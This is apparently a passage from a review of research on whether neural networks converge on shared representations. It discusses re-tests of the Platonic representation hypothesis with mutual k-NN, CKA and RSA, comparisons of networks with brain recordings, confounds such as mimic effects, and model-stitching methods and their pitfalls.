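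Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap stayed roughly constant across all gallery sizes when *k* was set to 1% of the gallery (*k* = *n*/100). This is about the same share as ten neighbours out of 1,024, and it equals 10,000 neighbours in a gallery of a million. On a million pairs, the link with language-model capability vanished at *k* = 10 and returned at *k* = 10,000.

The original score requires little agreement between networks. In a simple model, two networks agree only about which of 14 equally common categories each item belongs to, so an item's neighbours are a random selection from its category. With 1,024 items, each category has about 73 members, and the expected overlap at *k* = 10 is 10/72, or 0.14, which is the level Koepke and colleagues measured. Yet an item's category provides only log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, of the 10 bits needed to identify it. The overlap falls as the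 gallery grows if *k* is fixed, but hardly changes if *k* = *n*/100.

The real models agree on somewhat more than this. The imaginary pair would score 0.014 at *k* = 1, a quarter of the real figure, and its overlap would halve with each doubling of the gallery, whereas the real models' overlap falls by a third. Vision and language models seem to agree on more than broad categories, with the agreement weakening steadily at finer scales.

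Koepke and colleagues checked several other explanations for the fall in scores. The scores still fell when they chose the best layers separately for each gallery, and when they used larger models or other model families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by a Gemini model raised the scores at every gallery size, but they still declined as the galleries grew. Smaller tests comparing text with video and text with audio, using galleries of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

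They also relaxed the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. They used a dataset with 11 generated captions per image and 12 generated images per prompt, added the alternatives one at a time, and counted a match whenever the retrieved item came from the right source. The scores fell again. They treat this as a flaw in mutual *k*-NN, because an image surrounded by versions of itself has different neighbours from a caption that has no such versions, whether or not the models agree.

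### Newer language models and richer captions

To see whether the 2024 trend continues, Koepke and colleagues assembled 55 language models, fitted a line to the original ones and checked whether it predicted the alignment of new models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of science questions, general knowledge, mathematics and logic, *R*² was between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 is perfect prediction and a negative value means the line did worse than simply predicting the new models' average. Alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off. Leaving out models with additional training after pretraining made the predictions worse.

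The result depends on how a language model's ability is measured. *R*² was 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text, which is close to the measure used in the original experiment, so the trend partly continued. Alignment still seems to rise a little with skill at predicting text, but not with the reasoning skills in which recent models have improved most. All of these comparisons used only DINOv2 models for vision, and alignment might have been higher with a stronger vision model.

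Koepke and colleagues tested whether incomplete captions alone limit the agreement between vision and language models. If they do, better captions should raise it to the level found between two vision models. On ImageNet, with generated captions of increasing length, agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Cross-modal CKA reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models, but cross-modal RSA reached only 51–58%.

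Recomputing the scores with only the largest principal components of each model helps explain why the two measures differ. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Those three components accounted for about 30% of each model's variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. Each model's own ordering of distances depended on the smaller components, and these were similar between models of the same modality, so they were not noise. A high CKA between a vision model and a language model can therefore come mostly from about three components.

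Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities agree on broad categories but organise the detail differently. Their class-by-class results fit this conclusion less well than the truncation experiment does. Cross-modal RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling within single ImageNet classes, compared with 51–58% for all images together. Between class averages it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. If fine detail were the main source of disagreement, the within-class percentage should be the lowest of the three. However, the ceiling may be lower within classes, which would raise that percentage.

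The longer captions also showed a limit of Gröger and colleagues' calibration study, because calibration cannot restore agreement that brief captions prevent. On the original 1,024 images, richer captions raised cross-modal CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64. The Wikipedia captions were so brief that even two language models from different families represented them less similarly. In their acknowledgements, Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, for openly discussing their disagreements.

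### Neighbours and distances

You et al. objected that comparing mutual *k*-NN with CKA changes two things at once, because mutual *k*-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*. This tree is the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all *n* inputs into one network with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

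They then added distances to both measures. Each shared neighbour or link counts in full only if its length is the same in both models, after division by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. Otherwise its weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log \tilde d_X-\log \tilde d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller *τ* is stricter. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and nearly zero at *τ* = 0.01.

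On the 204 pairs, tree overlap rose with model capability much as mutual *k*-NN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring similar distances lowered both.

| Strictness | Local score retained | Global score retained |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| *τ* = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| *τ* = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues conclude that models converge in which items are related, at both scales, and much less in distances.

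The fall in the table is partly a matter of definition, as they acknowledge, since a smaller *τ* must lower the score. The retained shares at *τ* = 1 and 0.1 are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10–20%. A difference that small could indicate fair agreement, but even unrelated lengths may be this close because distances in high-dimensional spaces fall in a narrow range. Comparing two vision models at the same *τ* would help interpret these figures. The better evidence is that the trend with capability flattened as *τ* fell, in both language and vision models and at both scales. It also flattened for 143 pairs of video and text models.

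Gröger and colleagues had already argued, from RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, that different models give inputs similar neighbours but not similar distances. The raw scores were close to 1, and after calibration most were no better than chance. But a kernel that narrow may leave almost nothing to compare. On unit-length vectors, with a bandwidth of 0.1 and the average closeness that Koepke and colleagues measured, an input would have almost zero similarity even to its nearest neighbour. Each table of similarities would then contain little except each input's similarity to itself, and any two such tables look alike. The test by You and colleagues is more informative because it directly examines the lengths of links that both models have.

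The claim about global structure is weaker. Any minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise one could add that link and remove a longer one without disconnecting anything. Shi and colleagues note this and find that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree are nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual *k*-NN with *k* = 1, which explains much of the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increase with model size.

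Two models could also put all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. They would then have identical neighbours and trees but a low CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in an idealised setting when two networks learn the same relation through different contrastive objectives, but they did not find it in real models. The best increasing function from one model's squared distances to the other's explained only about 0.1% more of the difference than a shift and a rescaling did. Vision and language models differ in which pairs they place further apart, and no single stretching of the scale can correct that.

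### Local, coarse or relational

Much of the dispute comes from the word "local". Gröger and colleagues' neighbourhoods contain ten items out of 1,024, and Koepke and colleagues show that agreement at this scale behaves like agreement about coarse groupings. You and colleagues are right that the surviving agreement concerns which items go together more than how far apart they are, but their trees add little evidence that this agreement is global. "Coarse" describes the results best, though some agreement continues at finer scales.

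*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a mechanism for this pattern. It models a network's representation of an input *X* as

$$f(X)=A\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M(X)\bigr)+\text{noise}.$$

*Z*(*X*) is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and is the same for every network. *M*(*X*) is how strongly a particular network expresses each attribute, and the columns of *A* are the directions that network uses for them. If those directions are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, two inputs with many attributes in common are close together in every network. The strengths and directions can differ between networks, so the overall geometry can too. In the proof, the number of common attributes that guarantees closeness is larger than the number that closeness implies, so the proof does not ensure that two networks agree on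 the ten nearest neighbours. One would therefore expect networks to agree about broad groups and disagree within them.

Several experiments in the paper support the model. Features extracted with sparse autoencoders often align better across modalities than the activations they come from. Subtracting each model's average vector raises alignment. Language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as expected if scarce data leaves more noise. The paper also suggests a different reason why wider networks agree more. In 30 models, the directions for different attributes were closer to orthogonal in wider layers, which would reduce interference between attributes and so be a real benefit of width rather than a statistical artefact. Both effects can occur together, and the argument does not undermine calibration, which shuffles the networks' actual activations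 and does not assume they are random.

The list *Z*(*X*) is close to what a shared abstraction would be, but none of the re-tests identifies such a list. Shuffling cannot identify one, because it only rules out the possibility that two representations are unrelated. Two networks that agreed only on whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors would share 1 bit if there were equal numbers of each. Their neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 would be about 0.020, twice the chance level and some ten standard deviations above it, so they would pass the test as surely as any of the 204 pairs did. Two networks that stored identical information in unrelated geometries would fail it. Mutual information could not serve as the score in this test, because shuffling usually leaves it unchanged.

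A stricter test than a shuffled baseline compares networks' similarity with the similarity already present in their inputs. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what a simulated environment would look like after an action, each receiving its images through a different frozen vision model. These vision models already resembled one another, so any two predictors would easily have beaten a shuffled baseline, which could not have ruled out inherited similarity. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore measured the frozen models' neighbour overlap as well. After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually overlapped less than the frozen models did. By the tenth pass their overlap had often risen again, mainly among predictors whose vision models were transformers, while in some environments each predictor had moved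 further from its own input. That pattern is hard to attribute to inherited similarity.

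## Comparisons between networks and brains

Comparing networks with brains might test the human-compatibility part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comparing networks with one another cannot do. In 2024, Huh and colleagues cited earlier brain studies as further evidence of convergence, but ran no brain experiment of their own. They suggested that brains and networks form similar representations because both must extract structure from images, text and sounds, and because people train networks on tasks that human vision also evolved to perform.

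### How researchers score a network against recordings

Researchers show the same stimuli to a network and to people or monkeys. They mostly record people's responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. The responses form a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel or sensor, so RSA and CKA work just as they do for two networks.

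The most common method is an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts the brain's responses *Y* from the network's activations *X*. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, choose the weights *W* that minimise

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

on four fifths of the images, where *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. They then predict the responses to the remaining images. The *encoding score* is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which they compute for each voxel and often average.

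Even a perfect model could not score 1, because a person's recorded response to the same photograph varies from one viewing to the next. The highest score the recordings allow is called the *noise ceiling*. Suppose a voxel's response is a fixed signal plus independent noise, and its responses to two viewings of the same images correlate at *r*. A model that reproduced the signal exactly would correlate with the responses to a single viewing at √*r*. If *r* is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, and a score of 0.4 is 80% of the maximum. Some researchers instead estimate the ceiling from agreement between people, which excludes any signal specific to one person's brain.

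Mutual information (MI) fails for comparing networks with brains for a different reason than it does for comparing networks with each other. Noise keeps the MI between a network and a brain recording finite, so in principle it could separate good matches from bad ones. But estimating it would require the joint distribution of thousands of voxels, and there are few stimuli to estimate that from. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection that several of the studies below use, the eight participants have only 872 images in common, and each participant saw each image at most three times. MI would also depend on the scanner, because a noisier recording of the same brain has lower MI with the network. Finally, each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so information encoded in their individual patterns may be missing from the data.

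If the predicted and actual responses of a single voxel are jointly Gaussian, their correlation determines how much information they share. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 0.16 bits, and a correlation of 0.09 to about 0.006 bits. Summing these figures over voxels would not give the total shared information, because neighbouring voxels carry much the same signal.

### Dimensions that networks share with one another

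Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the parts of a network that resemble the brain also appear in other networks. They extracted more than 200,000 principal components from the layers of many vision networks and gave each component two scores on the 872 shared photographs. A component's *universality* is the median correlation between its actual values and those predicted by regression from another network's activations. Its *brain similarity* is the average correlation when the values are predicted from one person's fMRI responses instead. An encoding model does the reverse, predicting brain responses from network activations.

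Most components were specific to one network and scored low on brain similarity. A small group scored high on both similarity to other networks and similarity to the brain, and almost none scored high on brain similarity alone. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores, before and after Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance.

| Networks in the set | Correlation | With variance rank controlled |
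|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random seeds | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 with different training tasks | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Controlling for variance matters because high-variance components tend to be the most universal. The control weakened the relationship between universality and similarity to the brain but did not remove it. The correlation was strongest in the untrained networks, so it is not by itself evidence that networks *learn* the representations that brains have. The level of the scores is better evidence, because the universal components of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained networks.

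The universal components were also more closely related to meaning. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the second-to-last layers of the networks trained on different tasks, and used RSA to compare them with a language model's representations of the photographs' captions. The score was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components of untrained networks.

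Finally, they reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and recomputed its RSA score with the visual cortex. For trained networks, the scores rose slightly. RSA depends mainly on directions with high variance, so this result may show only that a few dimensions are enough to produce a typical RSA score, not that people and networks share fewer than ten visual abstractions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about natural scenes is spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions in the cortex, and that different people share these dimensions. Human brains therefore share far more than ten dimensions, and RSA is a poor way to find out whether networks share the rest.

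Chen and Bonner's regressions help by examining each component separately, but noisy recordings make it hard to detect a match in a component that affects the brain's responses only slightly. Adjusting for the reliability of the recordings left the overall trends unchanged. Chen and Bonner point out that universality is relative to the networks in the set. If researchers trained a group of networks to count red pixels, the count would be highly universal among them but nearly useless. Their main networks all learned from natural photographs, though a preliminary analysis of networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places also found shared dimensions that matched the brain.

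### Model size, training and the choice of images

Ready-made models usually differ in size, data and training method all at once. To vary these factors separately, Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels.

Training made the largest difference. The average encoding score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and its best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Size mattered much less. A model with 21 million parameters scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107, a statistically significant gain, but only 0.011 for a fiftyfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the regression more activations to combine, and that alone could produce a gain this small. The scores are raw correlations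 that aren't normalized by a noise ceiling, so they don't measure how much of the predictable signal the models captured.

The comparison of training images by Raugel and colleagues avoids the problem of width because it uses three copies of the same 300-million-parameter model. They trained each copy on 10 million images of one kind, either ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, and the copy trained on ordinary photographs became the most similar. The researchers suggest that this is because ordinary photographs resemble what human brains have learned from. However, the test images were also ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to the other two copies. Recording people's responses to satellite images would show whether the copy trained on photographs did best because its training images resemble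 what people see or just because they resemble the test images.

The order in which the similarity developed is more suggestive. The model matched early visual areas first and prefrontal areas much later. Areas that took longer to match tended to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and to have less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85). These correlations are not independent evidence, because the time an area took also correlated at 0.91 with its distance from the primary visual cortex. Anything that changes steadily from the back of the brain to the front would produce similar figures.

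### Where people agree with one another

In *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) compared two RSA scores in each region of the cortex, one between different people and one between people and vision models. To keep the timing of the scanning sessions from inflating the score between people, they compared one person's first viewing of an image with, for example, another person's second.

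Vision models matched the brain best in the regions where people's brains best matched one another. A single curve relating the two scores explained 94% of the variation across regions, and 70% and 81% in two other fMRI datasets. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla conclude that brains and models converge on a common way of encoding natural scenes.

Differences in noise between regions could produce much of this relationship. If two people share a geometry in some region, their recordings have independent noise, and their scores correlate at *r*, then a noiseless model whose geometry correlates with the shared one at *c* will have a score of

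$$c\sqrt{r}.$$

The fitted curve, 0.33 × *r*^0.54, is very close to this form with *c* at about 0.3. So the models seem to capture a roughly constant share of the common geometry in every region, and the 94% figure mostly reflects how much signal quality varies. A correlation of 0.3 also leaves about nine tenths of the variance in the shared geometry unexplained, even though the researchers used each model's best layer for each region.

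This relationship does not always hold. Language models that received captions of the same images had negative scores in early visual areas, where people agreed most. They scored higher than vision models in one lateral region towards the back of the cortex, which responds to people and animals. The captions do not supply what the vision models capture in early visual areas.

### Testing the 2024 explanations on language and the brain

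If capable models and brains both approach the same representation of the world, whatever makes models converge should also make them more similar to brains. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, checked this prediction against 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. They looked at whether models were more similar to brains when they were larger and more capable, or had trained on more tasks or more kinds of data. They judged qualitatively whether each study agreed with the prediction, and did not combine the results into an overall estimate.

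Training on several kinds of data has the most consistent support as a way to increase similarity to the brain. Models that combine images or sound with text tended to predict brain activity better than models of text or images alone, especially in regions that handle meaning. The evidence on training tasks is mixed. Aw and colleagues evaluated 25 models and found that training to follow instructions improved brain similarity by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they controlled for model size.

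Studies conflict on whether larger and more capable models predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that prediction accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. Lin and colleagues then compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions of words, and that further improvement in predicting text did not make brain predictions more accurate.

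López-Cardona and colleagues still count the evidence on size as support for the hypothesis, which gives that evidence too much weight. Lin and colleagues control for layer width, which could distort most of these results because 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models. Hosseini and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with models steadily becoming more like the brain as they improve, unless scores had already reached the recordings' noise ceiling.

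*Alignment between Brains and AI*, a much larger study first released in 2025, compared 630 models with fMRI responses to natural scenes. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. Because the participants were looking at pictures, the language result concerns the meaning of visual scenes, not how the brain processes sentences. The correlations are across existing models, so they cannot separate the effect of performance from the effects of model size and training data, which usually vary with it.

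### Chance agreement in small samples

Ordinary CKA is least trustworthy on brain data, because there are often more voxels than stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared two convolutional networks with fMRI responses to 720 object images and MEG responses to 1,854.

The size of a brain region can determine its similarity score. In the data Murphy and colleagues analysed, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had 112. If all the voxels were independent noise, the approximation they cite would give the visual cortex a CKA of about 0.76 with a layer of 100,000 random activations, and the face area about 0.37. A researcher might then report that the network resembles early vision more than face perception.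 Real voxels are correlated, which lowers these chance scores, but the bias towards larger regions remains.

When Murphy and colleagues shuffled the images so that each brain response was paired with the wrong one, ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA dropped to zero, as it should. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA was small but positive for fMRI in early visual areas, and it recovered the well-known pattern in which early areas match early network layers and later areas match later ones. Debiased CKA showed no similarity between the networks and MEG responses.

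The MEG signal and the networks may still have something in common despite that null result. Raugel and colleagues used recordings of responses to 22,500 images from the same MEG project. Their regression predicted the responses starting about 70 milliseconds after an image appeared, although the correlation was only 0.09. Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or different preprocessing would help.

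### Confounds in the stimuli

Shuffling and debiasing can establish that two systems respond to the same images in related ways, but not that they respond to the same features of those images. For example, if glossy objects also tend to be round, a system that registers only gloss and another that registers only shape could have similar geometries. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a *mimic effect* in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

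Dujmović and colleagues showed that a network can resemble a brain under representational similarity analysis (RSA) while relying on different visual features. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, such as faces, boats and fruit. They added a small white patch to copies of these images, in a position that depended only on the category, and trained a network to classify them. They chose the positions so that categories with similar responses in the monkeys had patches close together. The network learned to rely entirely on the patch, and without it the network's accuracy was near chance. Its RSA score with the monkeys nevertheless matched that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

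The score fell when the researchers removed the patches or trained networks on patches in unrelated positions. They call this dependence on the stimuli a *modulation effect*.

The researchers copied the monkeys' geometry into the patches, which would not happen in nature, but their last experiment partly answers this objection. They placed a single pixel in each image according to its category, with animate things near one another and faces near other faces, and used no brain data to do so. A network trained on those pixels matched the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normal network did. Colour and texture plausibly follow the same hierarchy, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in many ways. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that false inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments show that such inferences are possible and plausible,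 but, as they acknowledge elsewhere, do not show that these confounds produced any published score.

Measuring MI would also have failed to show that the patch network encodes nothing about what a face or a boat looks like. The patch reveals the category, and the monkeys' responses do too to some extent, so the two systems share up to 3 bits about which of eight equally common categories an image belongs to. Detecting the difference between the systems requires changing the images.

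Some philosophers would reply that the geometry *is* the representation, because a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. On that view, the patch network and the monkeys do represent the categories alike. The modulation effect is still awkward for this view, because the likeness disappears on other images. The effect also occurs without artificial patches. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that agreement between people in the lateral region vanished for scenes without people or animals, and that both kinds of agreement were largely confined to early visual areas for pictures of isolated objects.

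### Rankings that change with the measure

Many brain studies aim to find the most brain-like model, but which model ranks highest can depend on the similarity measure. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a 2023 survey since updated, describes a 2024 comparison by Soni and colleagues across several brain datasets and many models. They found that different measures gave inconsistent results, both within and between models, which undermined some of the field's published conclusions. They also found that researchers often chose a measure for its mathematical elegance or because others used it, rather than because it suited their question.

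Regression and linear CKA can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a brain region has two independent dimensions that account for 90% and 10% of its variance, and there is no noise. Network A encodes both with equal variance, and network B encodes only the larger one. Regression ranks A higher, since A predicts all the variance in the brain's responses and B predicts 90%. Linear CKA ranks B higher, with a score of 0.99 compared with 0.78 for A.

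Regression can also make very different networks look like equally good models of the brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human fMRI responses to 62 object images. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the responses well. This could mean that the networks had converged on human-like representations, or that a flexible fit to 62 images hides their differences. In tests that used a known network in place of the brain, the wrong architecture sometimes scored higher under regression than the correct one.

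Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that the choice between measures cannot be purely technical. Different measures identify different mechanisms as common to networks and brains, and RSA itself provides no way to determine which of these mechanisms matter for recognising objects.

### From brain scores to human abstractions

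A high brain score shows that some pattern in a network correlates with some pattern in a brain recording, but behaviour is better evidence of whether the person uses that pattern. Hebart found that vision models with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in the human inferior temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments about sets of three objects (0.76). The more universal half of each model's dimensions also predicted these judgments more accurately than the other half. Training models further to match human behaviour made their dimensions more universal. Because this last result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that the dimensions networks share overlap with ones people use, at least for comparing objects.

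It helps to test whether networks and brains share a specific abstraction, instead of relying on a total similarity score. The best candidate in these studies is the distinction between living and non-living things. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that it was the main dimension people shared in the lateral region, and that removing it reduced people's agreement there by about 22%. But photographs of animals also differ from other photographs in texture, colour and background, so a network could match this dimension in the same way the patch network matched the monkeys. To rule that out, researchers would have to vary those properties independently of whether the picture contains an animal, show the same pictures to people and networks, and check whether both still separate living from non-living things.

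## Tests of whether one network can use another's representation

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations without changing either network. Some researchers instead feed one network's activations into another, delete units, or translate one model's vectors into another model's space, and check whether the result still works. An abstraction is shared only if both systems use it, and these tests come closer to checking that requirement, which similarity scores ignore.

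### Stitching

*Stitching* joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took up a method from 2015 and used it to test the Anna Karenina scenario. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train networks A and B separately and freeze their weights.
2. Run the images through B's layers up to layer *ℓ*.
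3. Add a small trainable layer, the *stitch*, that converts B's activations into a form A's next layer can take. In a convolutional network, the stitch computes the same weighted sums of channels at every position in the image.
4. Run the result through A's remaining layers, and train only the stitch, using the labels of A's task.
5. Compare the test error of the combined network with that of A alone.

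The difference is the *stitching penalty*:

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in S}L(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell})-L(A),$$

where *L* is the test error and *S* is the set of allowed stitches. If A misclassifies 5% of images and the combined network misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was large, especially at deeper layers. When they retrained all of A's later layers instead of training only a stitch, the test no longer distinguished a trained network from a random one.

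Networks that differed only in their random seed could be stitched together at every layer with at most about 3% additional error, as could networks trained on separate sets of images. On ImageNet, networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched into an ordinary classifier with at most about 5% additional error. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, CKA between the two kinds of network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the additional error from stitching never exceeded 3%. Someone looking only at the CKA scores might have concluded that some of the layers had little in common.

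CKA can miss this compatibility because it compares all the activity in a layer, including activity that later layers don't use. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation. If the original has 100 independent units and all the units have equal variance, linear CKA between the two versions is √(100/1,100), or about 0.30. A stitch can still recover the original representation by giving the noise units zero weight.

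Stitching can also give different results in each direction, which a symmetric similarity score cannot. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the first network improved. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. This supports a stronger form of convergence, in which better networks learn better versions of the same features. However, all these experiments used image classification and mostly compared networks of the same architecture.

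Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching to CKA partly because stitching results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. That intuition is the convergence claim itself, so it is a poor reason to trust stitching.

### Stitches that succeed too easily

Bansal and colleagues joined layers at matching depths. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also joined layers at different depths and were surprised that these pairings also gave high accuracy. They had expected each layer to be compatible with only a few nearby ones, because networks supposedly discard detail as they process an image. One explanation they considered was that some networks keep most of the detail throughout.

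Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether each layer's stitching similarity was highest with itself, and then whether it was highest with the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. They compared ordinary stitching with *direct matching*, which ignores the labels and fits the stitch to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the receiving network's own. One can score direct matching by the remaining distance or by the combined network's accuracy.

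| Method | Finds the same layer, ResNet-18 | Finds the same layer, vision transformer | Finds the twin's layer, ResNet-18 | Finds the twin's layer, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

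Guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and 8% for the transformer. Label-trained stitching often rated a different layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself.

Balogh and Jelasity traced this to the activations the stitch produced. They trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations, and in most cases the detectors separated the stitched activations from the normal ones perfectly. The stitch was producing unusual activations that happened to make the receiving network give the right answer. This sometimes happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and started as the identity map.

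Direct matching mostly avoids the problem, and it also did well on the tests that Ding and colleagues designed. When Balogh and Jelasity removed components from CIFAR-10 ResNets, direct matching had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the change in a linear classifier's accuracy, compared with 0.72 for CKA. The two were almost equal on ImageNet ResNets. A low penalty from a label-trained stitch is therefore weaker evidence of compatibility than it seems, though Balogh and Jelasity still consider a high penalty good evidence that two layers are incompatible.

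### Stitching networks that use different information

Even a stitch that works could join networks that rely on different features of the input. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built such cases from MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version of the data, each digit always had the same background colour, so either the digit's shape or the colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise colours behind random digits. They successfully stitched the colour network's layers into the digit network at every depth they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

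This result does not show that the two networks have different information about the label. Colour determines the digit in these images, so each cue carries the same information, about 3.3 bits. The networks behave differently when the colour does not match the digit, but the test included no such images.

Smith and colleagues therefore ran stricter tests, in which the input contained nothing that the receiving network had learned to recognise. The most extreme test replaced the sending network with *clustered noise*, which consists of a random vector for each class plus slight random variation for each example.

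| Source of the activations | Receiving network | Accuracy after stitching | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network, plain colour patches | Greyscale digit classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet classifier, from the fourth block | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet classifier, photographs of ten classes | Birdsong classifier, last layer | 88% | 78% |
| Classifier of images with altered textures | ImageNet classifier, last layer | 49% | 76% |

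The last row shows that some stitches fail. Clustered noise also failed in the ImageNet classifier's first two blocks, where accuracy stayed below 5%.

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes mainly to clustering. A linear map can send ten linearly independent class centres to any ten targets, so if a network has already separated its classes, training the stitch only requires matching each cluster to a label. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap more. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. This was easiest in the later layers. A low stitching penalty at a late layer may therefore mean only that both networks separate the same number of classes.

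Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this objection and try to repair the method. For each training photograph, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sending network's activations nearly match those for the photograph. They train the stitch on these synthetic images to reproduce the receiving network's response to them, then test it on real photographs. If the receiver depends on a feature that doesn't affect the sender's activations, the synthetic image will probably lack it, and the stitch will learn to reproduce responses that differ from the receiver's responses to the photograph.

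One test used a sender that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by a coloured pixel that indicated the class. With ordinary stitching, its deeper layers seemed highly compatible with a normal classifier. With the new method, agreement between the combined network and the classifier quickly fell to chance. The fall was smaller for a sender trained without labels on ordinary images, and smaller still for one that differed from the classifier only in its random seed. The new method also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, although ordinary stitching had rated the two kinds as similar.

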